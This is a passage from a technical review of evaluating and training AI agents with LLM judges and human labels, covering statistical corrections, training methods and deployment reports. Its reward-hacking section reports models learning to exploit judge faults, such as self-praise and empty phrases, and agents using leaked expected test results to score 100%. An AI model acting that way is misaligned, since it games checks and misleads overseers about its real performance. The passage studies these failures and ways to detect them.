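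PPI++ copes better with weak judges but can't get much out of them. Chen and colleagues simulated judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with the weakest judge they were about a tenth as wide as the formula's. The team then tried the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes as the calibration set:

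| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Recall and specificity formula | 76–96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ | 27–30 points |

The calibration sets had only about 41 to 49 votes each. By the usual formula, those votes alone would give intervals 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added no precision.

Most of this evidence comes from single answers, but *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares versions of coding agents on SWE-bench. PPI++ narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by about 5%, to 14.2 points, while ordinary prediction-powered inference widened it to 19.8 points. Intervals based only on the judge contained the reference difference 80% of the time, well short of 95%.

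Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 for pass/fail verdicts. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. He recommends at least 30 human labels for each agent or version, and his software gives no corrected results with fewer than 15.

### How to divide the labels

Because the correction formula uses recall and specificity, Lee and colleagues recommend choosing how many true successes and true failures to label. If both rates are high, the interval is shortest when

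failures / successes ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))

The team first labels a pilot sample of about 10 failures and 10 successes to estimate the judge's error rates. For the shop, the rule gives 102 failures and 98 successes, and the interval narrows from ±7.7 to ±7.3 points.

But the team doesn't know which runs are failures until someone labels them, as Choi and colleagues point out. To find 102 failures in a random sample, people would have to label about 265 runs. Those labels alone would give a margin of error of ±5.9 points, which is better than the optimised correction. The rule is useful mainly to a team that already has a stock of labelled failures.

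A team does know which runs the judge passed, so it can choose how many passed and failed runs to label, provided it weights the results by each group's share of all runs. In the calibration set, 84% of the runs the judge passed were true successes, as were 10% of the runs it failed. Weighting these rates by the 70% of runs the judge passed and the 30% it failed gives 61.5% again. Labelling 140 passed runs and 60 failed ones, in proportion to their shares, gives an uncertainty of ±5.1 points, while labelling 100 of each gives ±5.6.

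When many groups are small, splitting labels equally among groups can produce a much worse estimate than giving larger groups more. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when every group got the same number and 2.5 points when larger groups got more.

An equal split is still reasonable for studying the judge's mistakes, provided the team applies the weights when calculating rates. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, checked 50 runs that the judge had flagged as violations and 50 that it had cleared. The unweighted counts showed that the judge had correctly cleared 78% of the acceptable runs, but the weighted figure was 90.5%.

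### What the labelled runs have to represent

All of these intervals assume the team drew the labelled runs at random, either from all runs or from within known groups. Suppose instead that the shop's 200 labelled runs come from customer complaints and only 30% of them are successes. The judge wrongly passes more runs in this sample because more of them are failures, and its average error rises from 8.5 to 19.5 points. The prediction-powered estimate of the agent's success rate would then be 50.5% instead of 61.5%.

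The recall and specificity formula would still give 61.5%, as long as the judge is equally good at spotting the failures in both sets. Lee and colleagues regard this as its main advantage, and in their simulations it stayed unbiased when the success rate in the calibration set changed. But complaints mostly concern obvious failures, which the judge probably catches more often than subtle ones. Specificity measured on complaints would then be too high, and the correction too small. A random sample avoids both problems.

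Repeated attempts at the same task also add less information than attempts at different tasks. If the 200 labelled runs are four attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the attempts at a task nearly always end the same way, the human labels give little more information than 50 independent ones. The interval from the labels alone would then be about ±13 points instead of ±6.7. A team can account for this by resampling whole tasks rather than individual runs when it calculates the interval.

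The calibration runs must also be separate from the runs used to improve the judge. Otherwise, as Arawjo warns, the correction underestimates the judge's errors.

Calculations like these also assume that the team decided in advance how much to label. If a team checks the result every day and stops when it likes the answer, its interval will miss the true value more often than the stated error rate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often the team checks. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers the related case in which earlier answers determine which models people compare next.

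A new judge needs a new correction. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores for the same answers can change when only the judge changes, and that a newer judge isn't reliably better. The shop can still use its human labels, score the same 200 runs with the new judge, and recalculate the correction.

### Comparing two agents

A new agent is a bigger problem than a new judge, because the judge may make different errors on it. Suppose the shop's old and new agents both succeed on 60% of requests, but the new one writes more convincing closing messages. The judge correctly labels 95% of both agents' successes and 70% of the old agent's failures, but only 50% of the new agent's failures.

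| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's pass rate | 69% | 77% |
| Corrected with the old agent's labels | 60% | 72% |

The raw scores show a false improvement of 8 points. Reusing the old agent's recall and specificity increases it to 12, because the formula treats the extra passes as real successes and then divides them by 0.65. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the resulting error in the new agent's rate:

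error = [θ × (change in recall) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

Here θ is the new agent's true success rate, the changes are from the old agent to the new one, and J is the judge's value on the old agent. In the example, the error is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.65, or about 12 percentage points. Labeling more of the old agent's runs wouldn't reduce this error.

Fiedler tested this with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. A third of the questions formed the calibration set. On the biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points better. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

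| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, using Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, with separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The shared correction therefore made a wrong result much worse, and its interval still excluded zero. With the same total number of labels, PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead, but its interval also missed the true lead. The test split the questions at random only once, so an unlucky calibration set may be part of the reason.

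The judges also had an unusually hard task. They had to decide whether each model's reasoning was sound without seeing its final answer, but their verdicts were scored against whether that answer was correct. A judge that rightly rejected poor reasoning was therefore marked wrong if the model had still reached the right answer.

Checking whether the judge treats two agents alike takes many labels. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each agent and an interval for the difference. On the math questions, the calibration set had about 430 answers from each model, and the interval for the difference in J was −0.25 to +0.02. Although this interval included zero, the shared correction gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead when the two models were practically tied. PPI++ with separate labels estimated the gap at 0.9 points. It is safer to label runs from both agents, preferably on the same tasks, and correct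 each agent's score with its own labels.

A judge's scores can need correction even when they agree well with human scores overall. Arawjo had six LLM judges score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. The averages agreed well with trained human raters' scores (weighted kappa of 0.66), but an ordinary statistical test on them found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores showed none (p = 0.47). The judges had scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low, and with 860 scores even a small bias looked significant. Correcting the judges' scores with 30 human scores per topic removed the apparent difference.

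### When the human labels are wrong

Every method so far treats the human label as the truth. If people accept some failed runs, the corrected rate will be too high, and more labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Choi and colleagues show that the original formula also works for human labels, with the annotators' recall and specificity in place of the judge's. If the shop's annotators recognise every success but also pass 10% of the failures, their 61.5% should be corrected to (0.615 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 57%. To use this correction, the team needs to find out how often its annotators are wrong, for example by having experts recheck some runs. With one label per run and no such check, the team can't determine the true rate from the data.

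Mistakes that people and the judge share are harder to detect. Suppose a false closing message misleads the annotators on 8 of the 23 failures that the judge also passed:

| | Correct labels | With 8 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 61.5% | 65.5% |
| Judge's specificity | 70% | 78% |
| 95% interval | ±5.5 | ±4.9 |

The estimate gets worse, but the judge looks better and the interval gets narrower. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a way to combine several imperfect labels without any gold labels. It assumes that the labellers' errors are unrelated once the true label and other recorded features of the case are known. This is doubtful for agent runs, because some runs confuse both people and models. For *ScopeBench*, five people labelled each run in another set of 100. The judge disagreed with only one of the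 68 unanimous verdicts, and eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two people had also flagged.

When the judge and the gold label conflict, the gold label may be wrong. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the gold labels came from SWE-bench's software tests, and a separate automated reviewer checked a sample of the results. It disputed 49% of the passes that most judges had rejected and 23% of the failures that at least two judges had accepted, but only 3% of the results on which the judges and the tests agreed. Because the correction depends on these conflicts, a few wrong labels among them can change the result noticeably. A set of 200 calibration runs is small enough for a team to have two people label each run without seeing the judge's verdict, and to settle their disagreements before calculating anything.

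## Experiments in training agents on human labels

A corrected average is enough to report an agent's success rate, but training depends on the individual verdicts because the agent learns from each run. In the experiments below, one agent improved far more when trained on examples of recovering from mistakes than on successful runs alone. Models trained against a weak LLM judge learned to write answers that it accepted but stronger judges rejected. Few of the experiments compare human labels directly with machine labels.

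### How each label becomes a training signal

| Label | Use in training | In the toaster run |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Decides whether the agent imitates the run | The team drops the run |
| Rating or comparison | Forms a pair of a better and a worse run | The run is the worse half of a pair |
| Step labels | Exclude bad steps, or train a reward model that scores steps | The agent doesn't imitate steps 4 and 7 |
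| Corrected outcome | Supplies the action to imitate | Cancel the kettle's item number |
| Failure explanation | Becomes an instruction for a retry, or a change to the prompt | "Match the item number to the product before cancelling" |

Imitation training minimises this quantity:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

θ is the agent's adjustable parameters, aᵢₜ is the action at step t of run i, and hᵢₜ is everything in the run before that action. π_θ(a | h) is the probability that the agent chooses action a after history h. The weight wᵢₜ is 1 if the agent should imitate the action and 0 if it should not. A team that filters by verdict sets every weight in a failed run to 0. With step labels, it can set only the weights of the bad steps to 0 and still show those steps to the agent as part of the history.

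For preference pairs, a common choice is Direct Preference Optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair it minimises

L(θ) = −log σ(β[log(π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))])

The shared request and history are x, the chosen continuation is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. π_ref is a frozen copy of the agent from before training, β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the agent initially cancels the kettle and the toaster 20% of the time each. If training changes these to 30% and 10%, the part in square brackets rises from 0 to log 3, or 1.10. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64. The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it can also fall when both actions become less likely.

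Two ratings make a pair if their runs answer the same request. For ratings of efficiency, both runs should also have succeeded, because otherwise a run that failed quickly could rank above one that succeeded slowly.

In *reinforcement learning*, the agent attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. Training then makes the actions in attempts that earned high rewards more likely. The reward can come from a program, an LLM judge or a reward model.

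### Choosing runs to imitate

Suppose 400 of an agent's 1,000 runs succeed, and a judge with 90% recall and 75% specificity chooses which ones to keep for training.

| | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **400 successes** | 360 | 40 |
| **600 failures** | 150 | 450 |

The judge is right on 81% of the runs, but 150 of the 510 runs it keeps are failures, so 29% of the training data is wrong. Collecting more runs wouldn't lower that share. A stricter judge with 70% recall and 95% specificity would keep 280 successes and 30 failures, lowering the share to 10%. It would discard 80 more successes, but the team can replace those by running the agent longer, so precision matters more than recall here.

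On harder tasks, where only 100 of the 1,000 runs succeed, 71% of the runs the first judge keeps are failures. These failures are unlikely to be a random mixture, because judges tend to miss runs with false closing messages. The agent would therefore train on many examples of that fault.

The damage from training on failed runs seems to depend on where the runs come from. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports fine-tuning the language model GLM-4.6 on 1,181 tasks with and without a quality filter. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 0.405 to 0.205 without the filter and rose to 0.421 with it.

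In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They trained a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on runs that software tests had marked as successes or failures, then measured how many SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 27.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
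| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| Both, leaving out harmful steps in the failed runs | 32.2% |
| Both, leaving out harmful steps in all runs | 29.4% |

Training on failed runs alone nearly quadrupled the score. The runs came from a stronger agent. The team read 20 of the failed runs by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes, so a weak model could learn a lot from the rest. The model in *daVinci-Agency*, by contrast, was learning from its own runs, and its failures probably contained little it couldn't already do.

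### Step labels and outcome labels

The last two rows of the table use step labels. Claude 4 Sonnet read each run without knowing whether it had succeeded and marked steps that hindered the task. Leaving out the marked steps in the failed runs raised the score from 28.5% to 32.2% on the same 10,000 runs. The gain over using only the successful runs was 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3).

That gain is small compared with the noise, since two models trained the same way can differ by about 1.1 points. But the team also trained five models on failed runs alone, two of them without the harmful steps, and again found a gain of 1.1 points. When the team removed the marked steps from successful runs as well, the score dropped to 29.4%. The agent may need to learn from some steps that look harmful in a successful run, or Claude may have marked good steps by mistake.

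Claude's labels were poor compared with human ones. On 444 steps that people had labelled, its choice from three labels matched the human label 59% of the time, and it found only 28% of the harmful steps. The labels still helped, which is encouraging. Better labels might help more, but the team didn't test this by training a model on human step labels.

Human labels on individual steps have a longer history in mathematics than in agent runs. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on the steps of written solutions, to train a reward model that scores each step. *Divergent Paths* (2026) traces the practice of scoring unfinished work with such models to this kind of annotation.

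Labelling steps is expensive, so *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to label steps using only outcome labels. The model reasons about an attempt, labels each step, and then predicts whether the attempt succeeded. Training rewards only the final prediction, but checking the steps carefully makes that prediction more accurate, so the step labels improve too. A small model trained on 3,200 outcome-labelled attempts scored 85.2 (F1) on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. It beat every trained step-scoring model in the comparison, but not OpenAI's o1-mini.

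This may work less well on agent runs, which often contain several independent errors. A judge that detects the store credit at step 7 of the toaster run can correctly predict failure even if it misses the wrong item at step 4.

### Learning from corrections

A verdict identifies which runs the agent should copy. Successful runs contain few serious mistakes, so an agent trained on them sees few examples of how to recover from one. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of data using Qwen3.5-35B, a model that operates a desktop computer, and training sets with about the same amount of text.

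| Training data | Tasks completed from the start | Recoveries from its own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Successful runs | 13.8% | 0.35% |
| Recoveries from failed runs | 24.5% | 10.3% |

Training on successful runs slightly improved ordinary performance but did not improve recovery. Training on the recoveries improved both and raised scores on two other benchmarks.

To make a recovery, the team's software compared a failed run with a recorded correct solution, found the first decisive mistake, and replayed the run to a point up to 25 steps after it. A model then tried to repair the damage, receiving increasingly specific hints until its result passed a fixed check. The team deleted the hints and trained the agent on the repair. In the toaster run, a recovery might begin after step 5, and the agent would then reopen the order, restore the toaster and cancel the kettle.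 The model carries out every repair in the real software, so the tool results match the corrected actions, which they don't when someone edits an old log.

This is good evidence for training on corrections rather than verdicts, but weaker evidence for using *human* corrections, since people wrote none of the 8,577 recoveries. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, produced 22% of them, and some of the gain may come from its skill. The agent could see only its last 20 screenshots, and it never recovered when it took control 20 or more steps after the mistake.

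The amount of correction data can also matter. *Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* (2025) describes pairs that teach a phone agent to reverse a wrong action. With too many of these pairs, the agent kept navigating back, so the researchers limited them to about 2.5% of the training data. In Hu and colleagues' study, a training set made up entirely of recoveries didn't cause this problem, perhaps because those recoveries continue until the task is finished.

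### Using an explanation to guide a retry

A failure explanation can help without any training if the agent reads it before trying again. In a test by Hu and colleagues, ten graduate researchers marked the decisive mistake in 619 failed runs, and agents then continued the runs from points after the mistake. For the three strongest agents, the recovery rate was 18.0% with no hint, 24.3% when they were told that an earlier mistake existed, and 36.8% when they were told its location and type.

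Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, compared human explanations with machine ones. They restarted 144 failed desktop runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet just before the mistake:

| Explanation given to the agent | Failed runs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| The agent's own | 15.3% |
| From a separate diagnostic agent | 28.5% |
| From human annotators | 31.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is only five runs. In a second, more tightly controlled test, the difference was larger (21.5% against 29.2%). The team warns that the instructions differed in format, and in the first test the diagnostic agent also chose its own restart point, so neither comparison isolates the quality of the explanation.

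The machine explanations worked well even though the diagnostic agent chose the exact step that annotators had labelled as the failure in only 25% to 29% of these runs, depending on its language model. A low score for finding the labelled step can therefore understate how useful a diagnosis is.

*SearchAuditor*, published in August 2026, tests whether a model can write a useful repair for a failed web search. Its four annotators each labelled a separate share of 1,243 failed runs. For each run they chose the decisive step and its cause, then wrote a repair instruction and a rubric for judging other repairs. The instruction had to change how the agent searched without revealing the answer, and "search more carefully" was too vague. For the toaster run, the instruction might be to find the kettle's item number, restore the toaster and check the order before replying. The rubric would list each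 of these as a requirement.

With GPT-5.5, the SearchAuditor system got the step, the cause and the repair right in 32.3% of the runs, compared with 26.6% for the best alternative. When its diagnosis was right, its repair met every requirement 85% of the time, so diagnosis was the harder part. An LLM judged whether repairs met the requirements and agreed with a person 91.6% of the time. The annotators saw another model's suggestions before labelling, which may have anchored their choices.

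The retry test doesn't depend on those labels, because it counts only correct final answers. On a separate set of questions, the team resumed failed runs from the step each method blamed and added a message:

| Second attempt | Kimi-K2.6, 213 failures fixed | Quest-35B, 300 failures fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no guidance | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Resume with a general hint to reconsider | 5.6% | 4.7% |
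| Resume with a repair from one reading of the run | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Resume with SearchAuditor's repair | 17.4% | 10.3% |

Repairs based on a diagnosis succeeded roughly twice as often as a plain retry, but only when the diagnosis was good. A resumed run still contains the reasoning that led to the failure, and a poor repair can leave the agent stuck in that reasoning. A team without a reliable diagnosis would do better to restart the run. A model wrote the repairs in this test, so the result doesn't show how well the annotators' own repairs would have worked.

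Fixing one run also doesn't mean the agent has learned a general lesson. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) examines agents that turn failures into stored notes or edited instructions. Annotators found that some notes described what had caused a failure as a good strategy, such as an exhaustive search that had used up all the allowed actions. A note from the toaster run could similarly mislead the agent. "Cancel the second item on the order" would fix this run but cause an error in a later run where the customer wants to cancel the first item.

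### Where a program can give the reward

If a program can check the result, as in the toaster task, it is usually a better source of rewards than a person or an LLM judge. It always gives the same result the same score, can score millions of runs cheaply, and doesn't base the score on the agent's closing message.

A program that scores an agent's work still has to check the right thing. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a review of coding tasks for training whose tests had already passed an automated check. An LLM judge wrote deliberately inadequate fixes and ran them through the scoring program. It rejected 30.0% of the tasks because their tests were too loose, and it rewrote the descriptions of another 16.4%. An agent trained on the loose tasks could earn a full reward for an incomplete fix.

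The agent must also have no access to the answers. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents with file access found the expected results of earlier tests in their workspace. Runs that used these results scored 100% on all six test suites, compared with 35% to 89% for clean runs.

Another limit is the work of writing checks, because a model can invent thousands of phone tasks but someone has to write a check for each. Instead of writing each check, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GSAR*, save the final screen of a successful run, mark the parts that matter, and give it to an LLM judge as a reference. For some tasks the model couldn't complete, people supplied that screen by doing the task by hand, so the human label was a corrected outcome. The judge was more than 90% accurate on recorded runs.

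Some qualities have no exact check, such as whether a private detail belongs in a message, which depends on who will read it. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write messages using a person's emails, calendar and other private data. The researchers collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared two messages, marked private details that shouldn't be there and necessary details that were missing, and explained their choices. They then trained three small models with different rewards. The table gives the share of messages with neither fault.

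| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Nemotron 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9% | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Program that looks for listed words | 24.1% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on the human labels | 25.8% | 18.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads the human annotations | 27.3% | 28.1% | 32.6% |

The judge in the last row was an untrained copy of the model being trained. It read human annotations of two other messages for the same task before comparing the new ones. Without those annotations, training with the same judge left the agent worse than it was before, so the judge's usefulness clearly depended on them.

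It is less clear why the judge beat the reward model. The reward model learned from preferences and labels for leaked details, but not from the written explanations or the labels for missing details. Agents trained with the reward model left out necessary information in about 60% of their messages, more than before training. The comparison with the program is also imperfect, because the program used a different set of training tasks. The judges that scored the trained agents were also given human annotations, so they may favour an agent trained with a similar judge.

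### When the agent learns what the judge accepts

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge approves, including runs it approves by mistake. If a judge sometimes passes a run because of a confident closing message, the agent is rewarded for that message and will write more like it. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which the reward rises while the work doesn't improve.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured reward hacking by training a model on medical and science questions with one LLM judge and scoring its answers with three stronger ones. Every 25 training steps, they counted the rubric requirements that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three stronger judges rejected.

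| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the stronger judges on 83% of the medical requirements. But on HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, so the decline would not have been visible from that reward alone.

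The better judge's rubric mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise. Judges who compared the answers without the rubric preferred the answers the model gave before training.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the fault. On HealthBench, a model that started at 42.8 reached 47.4 when trained with the ordinary judge, but fell to 36.1 when trained with the one that rewarded self-praise.

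The model began exploiting some faults after 68 training steps and others after 478. It found a fault sooner when the rewarded habit was already common in good answers. Most successful agent runs end with a confident message, so an agent could learn early to exploit a fault that rewards such messages.

Both studies used single answers, but the problem also occurs with longer tasks. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot whose reward from a vision-language judge kept rising even though the robot never completed its assembly task. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), training collapsed and the model gave answers of fewer than 30 tokens, because the judge accepted empty phrases that sounded like the start of an explanation. The researchers then trained a new judge that resisted these phrases.

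### Keeping the judge accurate during training

*ZeroGUI* (2025) reports that false passes hurt the training of computer-use agents more than false failures do. Several remedies aim to reduce false passes by making the judge stricter. ZeroGUI's method asks a judge several times and can require a unanimous pass. It also hides the agent's text from the judge. Removing an agent's reasoning slightly lowered the average accuracy of Sun and colleagues' judges, but in training it may be worth losing some accuracy to avoid rewarding the agent for what it writes about itself.

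Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, instead used human labels to correct the reward. They measured the judge's recall and specificity on a separate set of labelled tasks. They then put each verdict, 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, into the formula for correcting a pass rate and used the result as the reward. For the judge in the selection example, a pass verdict gives a reward of 1.15 and a fail verdict gives −0.38, so the reward averages 1 for true successes and 0 for true failures. Across three benchmarks, training with the corrected reward raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points over no training and 5.1 points over training with the uncorrected judge.

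However, the formula gives every pass for a given operating system the same reward, whether the pass is true or false, so an agent that finds a reliable way to fool the judge still gets 1.15 each time. The measured error rates can also become outdated as the agent changes.

Fresh labels address that problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests retraining the reward model in rounds as the trained model changes. Exploitation of the reward model decreased with each round, but the benefit began to level off after three. The labels came from another reward model in place of people. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes WebRL, a web agent whose reward model also learns from the current agent's runs. Keeping a judge reliable through long training is still an open problem, according to the survey.

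A team can at least detect the problem early. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge every 20 steps. A constant difference may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a growing difference suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge. People can replace the stronger judge. If the shop's staff read 100 passed runs from each new agent version and find 8 false successes in the first version and 25 in the third, the team should stop training and use the new labels to repair the judge.

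## Reports from deployed agents and surveys of the teams that run them

Support workers can label an AI system's work while they answer customers. At Airbnb, this helped cut the time to update the models from three months to weeks. Other companies report large improvements in live tests, but those tests usually compare a new agent with an old one, so they can't show how much the labels contributed.

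### Labels from support staff at Airbnb

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a system that drafts replies for Airbnb's human support workers, who are the "agents" of the title. The system searches the company's policies and help pages, and a language model writes two drafts. The worker then records four kinds of label:

| Label | What the worker records |
|---|---|
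| Preference | Which draft is better, and by how much |
| Adoption | Whether the worker will use a draft, and why |
| Relevance | How useful each retrieved document is |
| Missing knowledge | Policies or facts the worker needed but the search didn't find |

A worker answering the toaster customer might prefer the draft that cancels the kettle but decline to send it because it offers store credit. The worker would then mark the store-credit policy as irrelevant and add the missing policy on card refunds. The labels for preferring and declining the draft help train the model that writes drafts, and the two policy labels help train the search.

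The worker also has to answer the customer, so a person and an LLM check the labels against the reply for contradictions, such as a worker who prefers draft A but sends draft B. An LLM-based filter then removes doubtful examples. It discarded 14.3% of the examples before the team trained the search models and 34.5% before the team trained the writing model.

The pilot involved 40 workers serving US customers through a messaging channel that allowed hours for a reply. Each worker labelled about 11 cases a day, and together they labelled more than 5,000. According to Zhao and colleagues, they remained about as productive as workers who did no labelling. The team compared its original models with two retrained versions, one using the live labels and the other using "offline" labels that people had made separately from customer work.

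| Score | Original | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents in the top 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 results that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources a person cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The offline labels alone produced between 40% and 70% of each gain, so the benefit of labelling during live work is smaller than a comparison with the original models suggests. The test examples also came from the live process, which may favour the models trained on live labels. When the team switched off the LLM filter, the first, second and fourth scores fell to exactly the offline version's scores, so much of the advantage may come from the filter.

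The clearest benefit was speed, though an automated retraining pipeline also contributed to it. Staff did not have to label everything while the customer waited. In a test on about 2,000 cases, labeling after the conversation made a clear difference only to the missing-knowledge labels, whose agreement with the reviewers fell from 76.5% to 63.9%, possibly because staff forgot what they had needed to look up.

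The median times for the four labels add up to about 6 minutes per case, but the averages add up to almost 16. At 11 cases a day, labeling takes about an hour by the medians and nearly three hours by the averages. Zhao and colleagues prefer the medians because a few labels took very long. The averages are better for planning staff hours, unless the longest times came from workers leaving the form open.

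Having several kinds of label also helped the team raise helpfulness without lowering the citation score. Training on strong preferences raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only drafts that workers had also adopted, both scores ended above their starting points, with helpfulness at 0.718 and the citation score at 0.137.

### What the control groups compare

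Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, has tested five support agents on live traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent for late bank cards in most detail. Three operations analysts labelled 90 to 888 examples for each of its LLM judges and explained every label. The majority label became the gold label, and GEPA used the explanations to improve the judges' prompts.

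Accuracy on held-out examples rose by 3 to 20 percentage points for the four judges with published results. The largest gain was measured on only about 27 examples, because that judge had just 90 labels in total. The improved judge got 24 right, only three more than it would have got by always choosing the more common label.

The company used the judges to drop weak versions of the agent, then gave the others to 1% of customers and later to more. Customers' willingness to recommend the service after a conversation rose by 37 points on the company's scale, and the share of customers who didn't need a human rose by 29 percentage points. However, the original agent could only search help pages or transfer the customer to a person, while later versions could also track deliveries and reissue cards. The live tests are good evidence that the new agent was better than the old one, but the company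 didn't give any customers an agent that had the same tools and was developed without labels, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

Versions in which the judges flagged fewer failures also tended to do better with customers. This supports using the judges to choose between versions, but there were only about ten versions, and new features could have improved both measures.

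Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer-service agent whose unresolved conversations go to human staff. The staff see the agent's attempted answer and up to 50 candidate answers from the help pages. What they mark determines the repair:

- If the right answer was there but ranked too low, the label goes to the ranking model.
- If the agent chose badly from good candidates, the label becomes a preference pair.
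- If nothing fits, someone has to improve the search or write a new help page.

After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of one sample of conversations correct, compared with 79.00% of an equally large sample from the older system. The two systems differ in many ways, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of labels either. In a narrower test that comes closer to measuring it, the team retrained only the ranking model, using 492 labelled queries and scores from a teacher model, and the number of correct conversations in a sealed set of 200 rose from 173 to 177. Training only the model that makes the final choice raised it to 181. Both gains are small enough that chance could explain them.

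A deployment report can establish some facts even without a control group. At Meta, a panel of LLM judges had assessed business agents for more than a year before anyone checked it against audited labels from live conversations. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) reports that the panel's Youden's J for detecting the agent's own failures was −0.022, no better than chance. By the final reported audit, J had risen to 0.55. The team had changed the judges, the guidelines and the reviewers' training in the meantime, so it is unclear which change helped.

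Meta's first reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. If the two disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. On whether the agent had completed the task, this gave higher accuracy than either the judge or the first reviewer alone:

| Agent | Judge | Human reviewer | Combined process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
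| B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Luo and Gao give no error margins for these figures. Late in the audit, the human labels no longer differed from the reference labels. Luo and Gao concluded that the audit could no longer measure the human reviewers, rather than that the reviewers were perfectly accurate.

### How runs reach a reviewer

No company can read every run for long, and each way of choosing runs gives a different picture of the agent.

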